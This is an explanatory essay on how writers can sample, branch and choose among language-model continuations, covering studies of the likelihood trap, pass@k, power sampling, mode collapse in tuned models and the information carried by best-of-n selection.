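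At a rate of one in two, getting a reasonable sample takes two draws on average. OpenAI didn't explain how its staff judged the samples or how many they read, so the figure is an impression. It applies to truncated sampling from a model whose training data OpenAI had filtered for quality. The 8 million web pages all came from links that had received at least three points from users of Reddit, a discussion site. Most writers would also set a much higher standard than "reasonable" for a sentence they want to keep. The announcement is still useful as an early statement by the developer that the number of tries depends on the opening.

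A year later, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues measured how human ratings of generated text relate to its probability. They gave a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of a text and had it generate 30-token continuations, which crowdworkers rated on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". As the probability of the continuations increased, their average rating rose and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap.

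They give three continuations of an opening about a company that has changed its phone menu. The per-token figures below are calculated from their log probabilities.

| Log probability of the 30 tokens | Typical probability per token | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| −229 | 0.05% | A jumble of names and broken words |
| −86 | 6% | A plausible complaint about the company's excuses |
| −23 | 46% | A few new words, then the opening again |

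Ratings peaked at a log probability of about −58, or a typical probability of 14 percent per token, and fell for more probable text. Only about one in 200 random samples was more probable than that, so ordinary sampling rarely reaches the range where ratings fall. Within the range where nearly all samples lie, more probable continuations tended to be better. The decline is a danger for programs that search for the most probable text or choose the most probable of many samples.

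Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues also compared twenty sampling methods and settings, using more than 38,000 paired ratings. Sampling from the model's unadjusted probabilities gave the most varied text and the lowest ratings. Lower temperatures and stricter truncation raised the ratings but made the continuations more alike. At equal variety, the methods received similar ratings until the text became quite uniform.

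### How many problems a base model can solve in many attempts

If good continuations are rare but not impossible, generating enough of them should eventually produce one. Researchers have tested this on problems where a program can check the answers. They measure coverage, also called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for a problem, they usually generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and work out how often a random set of k would include at least one of them:

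pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For example, if one of 16 attempts is correct, pass@4 is 25 percent. The overall pass@k is the average across problems.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), coverage increased roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts in several areas where answers can be checked. Each doubling of the number of attempts therefore added about the same number of percentage points.

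Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two base models with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning on the 120 AIME problems, and their results roughly follow this pattern.

| Attempts per problem | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-4B, trained | Qwen3-8B, base | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 27.3% | 42.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
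| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

For the smaller base model, each fourfold increase in attempts raises the share of problems solved by 10 to 12 percentage points up to 64 attempts, and the next increase raises it by 18. The share would rise much faster if all the problems were equally hard. If the model had its average success rate of 10.3 percent on every problem, it would solve 82 percent of them within 16 attempts, but it solved only 31 percent. It solves a few problems often and many others very rarely, so the average success rate is a poor guide to how many attempts most problems need.

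The models trained with reinforcement learning start well ahead of the base models, but their lead disappears by 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2025 and, according to Zhang, Lu and colleagues, took it as evidence that this kind of training mainly makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already reach. On that view, the base model's weakness is that it rarely produces a correct solution, and reinforcement learning makes those solutions common but somewhat reduces variety.

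Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23 percent chance of hitting the correct answer at least once in 256 tries. Zhang, Lu and colleagues graded only the final answer, so a lucky guess counted the same as a sound solution. Luck could also favour the base model because it gave a wider range of answers, averaging 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts compared with the trained model's 8.0. The narrow differences at 256 attempts are therefore weak evidence that a base model has caught up in reasoning. The trained model's advantage on a single attempt is much harder to explain by luck.

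Another objection is that pass@k, which measures coverage, shows only whether a correct path is still reachable, not how the probability is spread among paths and answers (*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, 2026). A problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts counts the same as one it solves every time.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues add that a trained model's own coverage understates the value of what it has learned. Their combination of the two 4B models, which took about 4 percent of tokens from the trained one, solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts. This was clearly more than the trained model solved alone, although the advantage over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices at a few positions are useful, and a system can use them while keeping more of the base model's variety.

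For a writer, the main lesson from coverage is that a model's typical output is a poor guide to the best it can produce. But coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, and someone still has to recognise the correct one. Researchers using a mathematics benchmark have an answer key for this, but a writer has to judge the continuations without one.

### Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts

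More probable text tends to be better, up to a point, so a program could try to raise the success rate by making likely text likelier. A low temperature does this one token at a time. Karan and Du instead raise the probability of each whole sequence to a power, α, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. They call the resulting distribution the power distribution.

The two methods can favour different tokens. Suppose a model has two candidates for the next token. Token A has probability 0.4 and leads to only one complete text. Token B has probability 0.6 and leads to six equally likely texts. With α = 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, the results are as follows.

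| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 40% | 60% |
| Complete texts | One, with probability 0.4 | Six, with probability 0.1 each |
| Squaring the token probabilities | 0.4² = 0.16, or 31% | 0.6² = 0.36, or 69% |
| Squaring the whole-text probabilities | 0.4² = 0.16, or 73% | 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, or 27% |

Suppose B is the more likely next token, but A leads to the single most likely full text. Lowering the temperature favours B, while sharpening the distribution over whole texts favours A. In a mathematical solution, B could be a tempting first step that leads to six different dead ends.

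No program can calculate the power distribution directly, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with a procedure that resembles the work of a Loom user. The program generates a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random earlier position, generates a new version from there, and decides which version to keep. It accepts the new one with a probability of

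min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old | new) / q(new | old))

where p is the model's probability for the text and q is the chance of generating one version from the other. A likelier version therefore usually replaces a less likely one, and the reverse happens only occasionally. After ten such rounds, the program adds another block. The chooser here is the model's own estimate of probability, with no person and no answer key.

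With α = 4, Karan and Du's procedure raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 78.5 percent of a reinforcement-trained version. But sampling at a low temperature alone reached 69.0 percent, which is most of the same improvement. They estimate that their procedure also generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later methods need less computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes one that takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as standard generation.

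Two studies from October 2026 cast doubt on this explanation. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing procedures don't come close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing. In practice, they keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest. On MATH-500, one such procedure scored 70.6 percent with the base model Qwen2.5-7B, and a much simpler program scored 70.0 percent. The simpler program ran 16 continuations in parallel. Every 64 tokens, it kept the four most probable and continued from copies of them.

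Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more closely. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B began producing very short outputs, because each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, which favors short texts. A five-token reply with a probability of 50 percent per token is about 1,200 times as likely as a particular 100-token reply with 90 percent per token, even though the longer reply is more plausible at every step. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power increases that ratio to about two trillion. The method worked better on the tuned version of the same model, where it beat every alternative they tried. They suggest that a base model lacks the strong expectations about length that chat training provides.

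On the harder AIME problems, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from Karan and Du's procedure. It also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent and nearly doubled the share with no final answer. On MATH-500 it improved accuracy by only two to four points, partly because Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, while Karan and Du's lowest figures came from unadjusted sampling. The larger gains Karan and Du reported therefore depend a good deal on a weak baseline.

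### From mathematics to prose

Some of this carries over to writing because it doesn't depend on having an answer key. A base model can produce continuations far better than its average one, a better opening raises the success rate, and a few choices matter much more than the rest.

Choosing by probability works less well for prose. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues tried to sharpen whole-text probabilities for prose in 2020, five years before Karan and Du. They excluded the most probable continuations to avoid the likelihood trap, but the method still did worse than temperature, top-k (drawing only from the k most likely tokens) or top-p at the same level of variety. One reason was that their single cutoff didn't suit every opening, and for some it removed almost half of the samples.

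In a separate test, crowdworkers compared pairs of samples with the same total probability, one generated at a temperature of 0.7 and the other without adjustment. They clearly preferred the lower-temperature samples, probably because a passage that is plausible throughout can have the same total as one that is very predictable except for a few bizarre words, which readers notice. These experiments used 30-token passages from a small model, so they don't rule out better results with a current one. Karan and Du tested their method on general requests, such as writing a movie review, and it improved the scores of all three of their models. But those scores came from another language model and measured how helpful the replies were. For one of the three models, a low temperature alone scored slightly higher than their method.

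The tasks also differ in what counts as success. A solution to a competition problem only needs to end with the correct number, even if its phrasing is dull or awkward. In a story, the phrasing is part of the result. A highly probable sentence is by definition predictable to the model, which is not a fault in a proof but often is in fiction. However, dozens of different sentences might suit the writer, so good continuations may be more common in fiction than correct solutions are on a hard mathematics test.

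A writer can't use published success rates to decide how many continuations to generate. It is more useful to generate fifty continuations of the actual opening, with the actual settings, and count the ones worth keeping. Even then, the estimate is rough. If three of the fifty are good, the estimated rate is 6 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent.

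## Where continuations diverge, and why base models diverge more

Fifty continuations give a writer little choice if they all tell the same story. How much they differ depends on where in the text the writer branches and on which model generates them.

### Choosing where to branch

The simplest rule is to branch after a fixed number of tokens, such as every 50. This requires no understanding of the text, but the fiftieth token may come where only one word makes sense. After "She put the kettle", nearly all the probability goes to "on". If the program samples normally from there, the branches will usually be identical until some later token. If it forces each branch to start with a different token, most of them will be incoherent. Reynolds and McDonell call fixed intervals naive for this reason.

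A reader can choose better places to branch by stopping where the story could go several ways, for example when Margaret has opened the envelope but hasn't yet read the letter. The reader judges by meaning, so they don't need the model's probabilities. But this takes time, and readers will tend to branch only where they can already imagine an alternative.

A program can also look for places where the probabilities are spread over many tokens. The usual measure is entropy:

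H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of one possible next token, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. They contribute 0.50, 0.50, 0.41 and 0.33 bits, for a total of 1.74. Four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, and a single certain token would give 0. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is about 3.3 here.

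Reynolds and McDonell proposed adaptive branching, in which the program samples distinct tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then starts a branch from each. A simpler version takes the tokens in order, from most to least probable. With a threshold of 85 percent, the four tokens above give three branches, because the first two cover only 75 percent and the first three cover 90. If one token has a probability of 99 percent, there is only one branch. Top-p makes the same cut as this simpler version, but here the cut sets the number of branches. The tree has long unbranched stretches between the places where the text could go in several directions.

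### When only the wording is open

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which may have little to do with uncertainty about the story. The probabilities in these two examples are invented.

| Text so far | Next token | Entropy | Effect on the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret was | glad, happy, pleased or relieved, 25% each | 2.00 bits | Almost none |
| She | had (95%) or hadn't (5%) seen the handwriting before | 0.29 bits | Changes who could have written the letter |

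The entropy at the first place is seven times the entropy at the second. An adaptive program with an 85 percent threshold would start four branches about Margaret's mood and only one about the handwriting.

A token's entropy equals the information it gives about the outcome plus the variation that remains once the outcome is known. In the first example, nearly all of the 2 bits are remaining variation. Entropy therefore limits how much a token can reveal about the outcome on average. But a token that comes up once in 20 runs can still change the story completely, and a writer who chooses by hand is free to pick it.

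*generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that displays a tree of candidate continuations with their token probabilities. It gives words with similar meanings similar colours, which makes it easier to see, for example, that four branches differ only in their adjectives. The program builds its tree by beam search, so it leaves out most of what random sampling could produce. Words with similar colours may also still lead to different continuations.

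### Resampling from every token

Researchers can measure how much each token matters by generating many continuations from every point in a text. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The model generated one response to a prompt. At each token of that response, the researchers took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation. The researchers then weighted the answers by probability to see how likely each outcome was at every point in the response.

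A token is a *forking token* if replacing it with another likely one leads to very different outcomes. In one example, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model generated the name Mia Sara in its first step of reasoning. From that token on, nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer.

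Some forks were in places where a reader would hardly look. In one math problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the next token opened a bracket and $504 if it didn't. Both were wrong, although the correct answer had been the most likely one at the start.

Bigelow and colleagues then used a statistical model to look for sudden shifts in the outcome, with about 30 examples for each task.

| Task | Responses with at least one sudden shift |
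|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| Factual questions that take several steps | 32% |
| Mathematics problems, multiple choice | 30% |
| Mathematics problems, open answer | 27% |
| Short stories | 7% |
| Keeping track of a coin | 0% |

The low figure for stories is weak evidence about ordinary fiction, because each story had to finish with one of two endings the researchers supplied, and they recorded only which one it reached. A token that changed the narrator or the genre didn't count unless it also changed the ending.

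A second analysis covers the tokens that the model could have drawn but didn't. It estimates the chance of completing a text without drawing a token that greatly changes the likely outcome. For stories, this chance averaged only 27 percent, even with the two fixed endings. As with bad tokens, small risks add up over a text. So a story may contain no sudden turn and still pass many places where a different token would have led to another ending. A writer can go back to one of those places and take the other token.

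Bigelow and colleagues suggest why one token can matter so much. A person who says "Billy woke up in a hole" when they meant "hotel" will probably not change the story to fit the slip, but a language model may well go on to tell a story about a hole, because the word is now part of the text it has to continue.

This method generates about a million tokens per response, so it is more useful for studying forks than for finding them while writing. These percentages also come from a tuned model, so they may not hold for base models.

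### Finding the passage that changes the expected outcome

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (September 2026) describes a test that takes much less computing. It comes from reinforcement learning, where a program can generate several continuations from one point in a solution and compare their results to find out which steps helped. Each continuation takes computing time, so the program can usually generate only a few branches per solution.

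To find a good branch point, the program goes to a number of line breaks in a finished solution. At each one, it temporarily adds the words "So the final answer is" and records the probabilities of the first token of the answer. It then measures how far these probabilities moved between one line break and the next, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

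The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 bit if they have no tokens in common. The program branches just before the passage with the largest divergence, so that the new continuations replace that passage.

A writer could try the same thing with Margaret's story by adding "The letter turned out to have been written by" after each sentence. Suppose the sister has an 80 percent probability and a neighbour 20 percent, and one more sentence changes these to 30 and 70. The divergence is 0.19 bits. A sentence about the kettle that left the suspects' probabilities unchanged would score 0, however many ways there were to phrase it.

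The study compared this test with other ways of choosing branch points. For each solution, the researchers generated 16 continuations from each of up to 128 line breaks to estimate how the chance of a correct answer rose and fell. They then scored each method on how well the ten line breaks it picked reproduced the full curve. They tested four models on two sets of difficult questions, one in mathematics and one in science. A method that looked for shifts in the expected answer did best in all eight combinations. Choosing by entropy did about as well as choosing line breaks without looking at the content. In one solution, it placed six of its ten branches after the answer was already settled.

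The researchers also trained three models with different branching rules. These are the average scores on three mathematics tests.

| Model | Branch at the midpoint | Branch by entropy | Branch by shift in expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 19.5% | 20.7% | 23.3% |
| Nemotron-9B | 40.9% | 40.0% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

The test helped two of the models and made almost no difference to the third. In programming, simply branching at the midpoint scored slightly higher for Nemotron, at 64.5 percent versus 64.0 percent. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of its training run, so differences of less than a point mean little.

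The experiments covered only mathematics and code, where every solution leads to an answer. A story has no such answer, so the writer has to choose which question about the plot to test. For example, testing who wrote the letter won't identify a sentence that changes whether Margaret forgives them.

### Texts become more predictable as they grow

Entropy at a single token doesn't show how much whole continuations can vary. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the *branching factor*, the effective number of options per token averaged over a text:

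B = 2^(H/N)

H is the entropy of the whole text in bits, and N is its length in tokens. If the four-token example above applied at every step, the branching factor would be about 3.3. Most of their tests used 50 continuations per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Because of the top-p cutoff, the figures somewhat understate the variety of unrestricted sampling.

The branching factor usually falls as a text grows, in both base and tuned models. It falls even when the prompt consists of random characters, so the fall can't be due only to a plot running out of possible developments. To test whether the model's own text was responsible, Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of an output with random tokens. The branching factor rose sharply at that point, then fell again as the model continued. In a separate test, it rose when a message partway through a task reported a problem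 with the plan.

This suggests that a writer will get more variety by branching early in a document. If a later passage has become predictable, adding an unexpected sentence may make its continuations more varied again. Random tokens had the same effect, though, so a high branching factor doesn't mean the continuations are good.

Yang and colleagues also warn that branching late harms quality. They took responses from a tuned reasoning model, generated new endings from the 25th and the 200th token, and report a large drop in accuracy on exam questions. This is puzzling, because if a model generates a beginning and then a fresh ending with the same settings, the full text has the same distribution as an ordinary sample, so average accuracy should not change. Something else in the set-up must explain the drop, such as how the researchers selected the beginnings or a difference in settings.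 Until someone identifies the cause, the experiment is a weak reason to avoid late branches.

### How tuning reduces variety

Yang and colleagues found that base models typically have a branching factor two to five times as high as tuned versions of the same models. The gap can be larger at the start of a response, where in one comparison the branching factor was 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. In a story-writing task, the base version of one model had a branching factor of 4.05. *Supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model on examples of good responses, reduced it to 2.35, and further training on human preferences reduced it to about 2.2. A ten-token passage therefore has the equivalent of about 1.2 million equally likely versions in the base model and about 2,300 in the final one.

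How much more a base model diverges than a tuned one depends on the model, the task and the settings. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor of Llama-3-70B was 1.31 for the base model and 1.28 for the tuned one. A writer who runs a base model at a low temperature may therefore lose much of the variety they chose it for.

A base model's continuations can also become less varied if the text resembles an assistant's reply. Yang and colleagues had a base model write responses, but let a small tuned model supply a word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor then fell. The researchers take this as evidence that tuning mostly steers a model towards predictable kinds of text it had already learned. This gives writers a reason to avoid openings such as "Sure, here's a story".

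A difference in branching factor could still mostly reflect wording. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* measures outcomes by comparing pairs of continuations generated from the same point in Qwen3-4B's solutions to mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the two continuations reached the same final answer 63 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the base model. Presumably, the trained model's answers matched more often partly because more of them were correct, which is what its developers wanted. A story has no correct ending, so the same agreement would be a disadvantage for a writer.

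In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1 with four tuned versions of it, in two sizes, on tasks where being predictable is a fault. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models came fairly close to an even spread, while Meta's tuned version answered "7" most of the time. In rock-paper-scissors against a program with access to the model's probabilities, the larger base model lost 15 more games per hundred than it won, and Meta's tuned version lost 50 more than it won.

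West and Potts also had three of the larger models write four-line poems on everyday topics. In each of four contests, people compared 15 poems, five from each model. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests and the most pleasant poem in none. Its poems had the worst median rank for overall preference, 10.5 out of 15, yet one of them won a preference contest. In this small study, most of the base model's poems were unpopular and a few were very good, which is the pattern a writer who selects among outputs would hope for.

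### "Mysteries of mode collapse"

People who steer base models had noticed the loss of variety before these studies. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a tuned model. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model gave almost the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer to the question. Many of the tokens in its replies had a probability above 99 percent. The base model's replies varied widely. The tuned model also kept ending a story about a lawyer for an AI system the same way, with the narrator leaving just as the plot was getting started.

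Janus found that editing the text often didn't change how it ended. When Janus changed a sentence in the middle of the reply about bugs, the model continued sensibly from the change and then returned to nearly the same conclusion. Janus calls such an ending an *attractor*. The usual method of steering fails here because a writer can choose a different branch and still get the same ending.

Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety either. A setting of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 soon produced nonsense. Suppose, for example, that one token has a probability of 99 percent, ten sensible alternatives share 0.9 percent, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1 percent. At a temperature of 2, the first token falls to 22 percent, but the sensible alternatives rise to only 7 percent, while the unsuitable tokens rise to 71 percent. There are too few sensible alternatives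 to gain much probability before the unsuitable tokens become more likely overall.

Janus originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce responses that people are likely to rate highly. Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. Janus added a correction and removed RLHF from the title. The observations still stand, but they aren't direct evidence about RLHF.

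*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post from Conjecture, where Janus had done this work, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples. It then repeats some of the tests with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model didn't share text-davinci-002's strong preference for 97 as a random number, and across several prompts the base model didn't consistently have the highest entropy. The base model davinci also made the narrator leave in six of ten attempts at the lawyer story, although these were sampled at a low temperature of 0.3.

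One reader replied that token entropy may be the wrong measure. If every story ends at a wedding party, the sentences leading there can still vary widely, so the entropy at each token can look normal. The same problem makes entropy a poor guide to branch points. Later measurements by Yang and colleagues fit the corrected account better than Janus's original one. In the story-writing model they followed, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the narrowing. In a second family of models, supervised fine-tuning caused more of it at 7 billion parameters, and training on preferences caused more at 13 billion.

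### The case for tuned models

Greater variety is useful only to someone who will read enough of it. Suppose readers rate a tuned model's passages at 6 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a base model's at 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the ratings are normally distributed, the best of 10 passages would average about 6.8 for the tuned model and 6.3 for the base model. The best of 100 would average about 7.3 for the tuned model and 7.8 for the base model.

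| Passages read | Best from the tuned model | Best from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

With these invented figures, the base model becomes the better choice after about 27 passages. A writer who reads five at a time would do better with the tuned model, unless they value originality more than the overall rating.

Poor sampling settings also hurt tuned models less. On science and mathematics questions, Yang and colleagues found that the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-70B were almost equally accurate at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, scoring 78.0 and 78.5 percent. With unadjusted sampling, the base model fell to 63.5 percent and the tuned one to 75.9. Part of the tuned model's better average may therefore disappear with good settings for the base model, though a nine-point gap remained between the 8-billion-parameter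 versions.

Judging how dull language models are from chatbots alone can be misleading. *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, on Gwern's website, argues that many writers mistake the effects of chatbot training for the limits of the technology. Even a tuned model can produce more variety with a different prompt. Janus got a fairly even spread of random numbers from text-davinci-002 by framing the request as a Python interpreter session. Giving the model examples that differed greatly from one another also helped.

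Another approach is to ask for several alternatives in a single reply. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method from 2025, does this and also asks the model for the probability of each. West and Potts found a related effect with random numbers. When they asked for ten numbers in a row instead of one, the tuned models came much closer to an even spread, and three of the four larger ones came closer than the base model. But the tuned models did this partly by avoiding repeats, which a random sequence would contain. Each alternative in a list depends on the ones before it, so a writer gets distinct options quickly but can't use them to estimate how often the model would produce each one.

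## How much control a choice gives

The more continuations a writer reads, the better the best one is likely to be, but each extra continuation helps less than the one before. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 4 continuations averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 averages 1.54 and the best of 100 averages 2.51. Going from 10 continuations to 100 therefore adds slightly less than going from 1 to 4.

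### Choosing with imperfect judgment

Those figures assume that the writer always recognises the best continuation. In practice, a passage that looks best on a first reading may look weak the next day. Let r be the correlation between the writer's ratings and the true quality of the passages. "True quality" could mean the writer's opinion after careful rereading. If each rating is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, a passage rated s standard deviations above average has an expected true quality only r × s standard deviations above average. The expected gain from choosing is then r times the figure for a perfect judge.

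A writer with an r of 0.5 gains 1.25 standard deviations by choosing from 100 continuations, about as much as a perfect judge gains by choosing from 6. For a writer reading ten continuations, raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 helps as much as reading 40. Rereading the three or four strongest candidates may therefore be a better use of time than reading thirty more.

The chosen passage also tends to be worse than it looks. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, r is 0.71, and on average half of the winner's apparent lead over an ordinary passage is error. Comparing more passages increases the apparent lead, and the average error in it grows too.

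The normal distribution is only an approximation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares the scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts with a normal curve and finds that they depart from it systematically, particularly among the very best and very worst responses. The approximation is therefore least accurate for very large numbers of continuations, so the figures for the best of 4 or 10 are more reliable than any figure for the best of 1,000.

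### Two ways to count the information in a choice

Specifying one of four continuations takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Anyone who has the same four continuations can recover the choice from those bits. Like the entropy of a token, this number is lower if the choice is predictable.

A second measure is how far choosing shifts the probabilities of the text that comes out. The usual way to express this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

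D = Σ q ln(q/p)

Here p is the probability of a continuation without selection, q is its probability with selection, and the sum runs over all possible continuations. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For the best of n continuations, the divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, this is ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats (0.92 bits). That is less than half of the 2 bits needed to specify which of the four continuations was chosen.

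The formula comes from ranking all possible continuations from worst (0) to best (1). A continuation at position u wins only if the other three samples are worse, so best-of-four multiplies its probability by about 4u³. A continuation near the top becomes four times as likely, one in the middle half as likely, and one a quarter of the way up a sixteenth as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this multiplier over the winners gives ln 4 − 3/4.

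Choosing the best of n samples can make a given continuation at most n times as likely. If a writer has a particular sentence in mind and the model would produce it once in a million attempts, best-of-four raises its chance to no more than one in 250,000, so it makes more sense to type the sentence directly.

| Continuations read | Gain, perfect judge | Gain, r = 0.5 | Bits to name the choice | Most the probabilities can shift | Highest win rate |
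|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.28 bits | 67% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 0.92 bits | 80% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 2.02 bits | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 6.6 | 5.22 bits | 99% |

The gains are in standard deviations. The win rate is how often the chosen continuation beats a fresh one drawn at random, as judged by the same chooser. It can't exceed n/(n + 1), because the fresh continuation has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best of all n + 1.

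Researchers long treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound and the true value can be far lower. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Choosing the best of 100 samples makes the good output almost certain. The divergence is then at most 1 bit, but the formula gives 5.2 bits.

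The formula is accurate when the model rarely produces the same continuation twice, which is usually true of a base model writing a paragraph at an ordinary temperature. The formula fails for a tuned model that gives nearly the same reply every time, because choosing among four such replies changes very little.

### Counting the bits in one image

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern applies this kind of counting to an image he made with Midjourney, an image generator. He made the image, a staring eye in a jar, to go with a quotation on his website's error page. He asks how much information he put into it, compared with picking an image at random.

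| Source of information | Gwern's upper limit, in bits |
|---|---|
| Over 9,000 earlier ratings that adapt Midjourney to his taste | 13 |
| A style reference he found on Twitter | 9 |
| A prompt of about 40 characters, at half a bit each | 20 |
| 5 to 10 rounds of choosing one image out of four | 20 |
| Erasing and regenerating about a ninth of the image | 2.1 |
| Choosing between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |
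| Total | 65 |

Gwern stresses that these are upper limits, because his choices were probably quite predictable. The entry for ratings, the least certain, is roughly the base-2 logarithm of 9,000, the information needed to pick one item out of 9,000. But if each rating was a choice between two images, 9,000 ratings could hold up to 9,000 bits, and nobody knows how much of that affected this image.

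Under these limits, ten rounds of choosing contribute no more than typing about eight words. The effect looks even smaller by the other measure, under which five to ten rounds of best-of-four shift the probabilities by at most 4.6 to 9.2 bits. Neither measure assesses whether the choices were good. A writer may also be able to recognise a sentence that they could never have written themselves.

Much of the information in a choice can be wasted. Gwern notes that many of the images he rejected were malformed or missed the point. In the story about Margaret, rejecting the continuation that turned into a school worksheet gave the model no information about this particular writer's taste, because almost any writer would have rejected it. Gwern estimates that a perfect image model could have reached the picture he wanted in fewer than 30 rounds of choosing among four images, without a prompt.

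He also compares the image with a typical blog illustration, which someone makes by typing one to three words and taking the first result. That adds less than 10 bits. His image holds about six times as much information, but he guesses it took about 100 times as much time and effort.

### Choosing passages or whole texts

Choosing after each passage requires generating much less text than waiting for a good complete draft. If a text has ten passages, each with a 1 in 4 chance of being good, a writer who keeps the first good version of each passage needs four tries per passage on average, or 40 passages in all. A writer who generates complete drafts until one has ten good passages needs about a million drafts (4¹⁰), or ten million passages.

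The second writer could save time by abandoning each draft at its first bad passage, but would still have to read about 1.4 million passages. The first writer's main advantage is that they can keep the good passages and replace only the bad ones.

The difference is smaller if the writer wants a good text overall but doesn't need every passage to be good. Suppose the quality of a text is the sum of the qualities of its ten passages, measured in standard deviations of a single passage. Choosing the best of four versions of each passage raises the total by 10.3. Choosing the best of four complete drafts also requires generating 40 passages, but raises the total by only 3.3, because strong and weak passages within a draft partly cancel out. The writer would need to choose from about 1,000 drafts to gain 10.3 this way.

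Both calculations assume that the passages are independent and that the writer can see every fault immediately. The first assumption is false because each passage affects the ones after it, though this can help or hurt the writer. The second is a bigger problem because a passage can read well and still ruin the story.

In the invented session, the sentence about the sister's visit was the best of four continuations, but it left the story with only one suspect. Suppose it rates 8 out of 10 as a sentence, and the one about the green tick on the calendar rates 6. If only 2 percent of the stories that continue from the sister's visit turn out well, compared with 20 percent of those that continue from the tick, the writer should keep the tick, even though a rule that always takes the best-looking passage would choose the sister's visit.

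### Scoring a passage by where it leads

A program can avoid some dead ends by judging each partial text by its *value*, the average score of the finished texts the model would produce from it. In the example above, if a good story scores 1 and any other scores 0, the sister has a value of 0.02 and the tick 0.20.

The most direct way to estimate a value is to let the model finish the text many times and average the results. With 20 endings each, the tick would lead to about four good stories and the sister most likely to none. But choosing among four candidates this way requires generating and judging 80 endings, so researchers usually train a second model to predict the value from the partial text alone.

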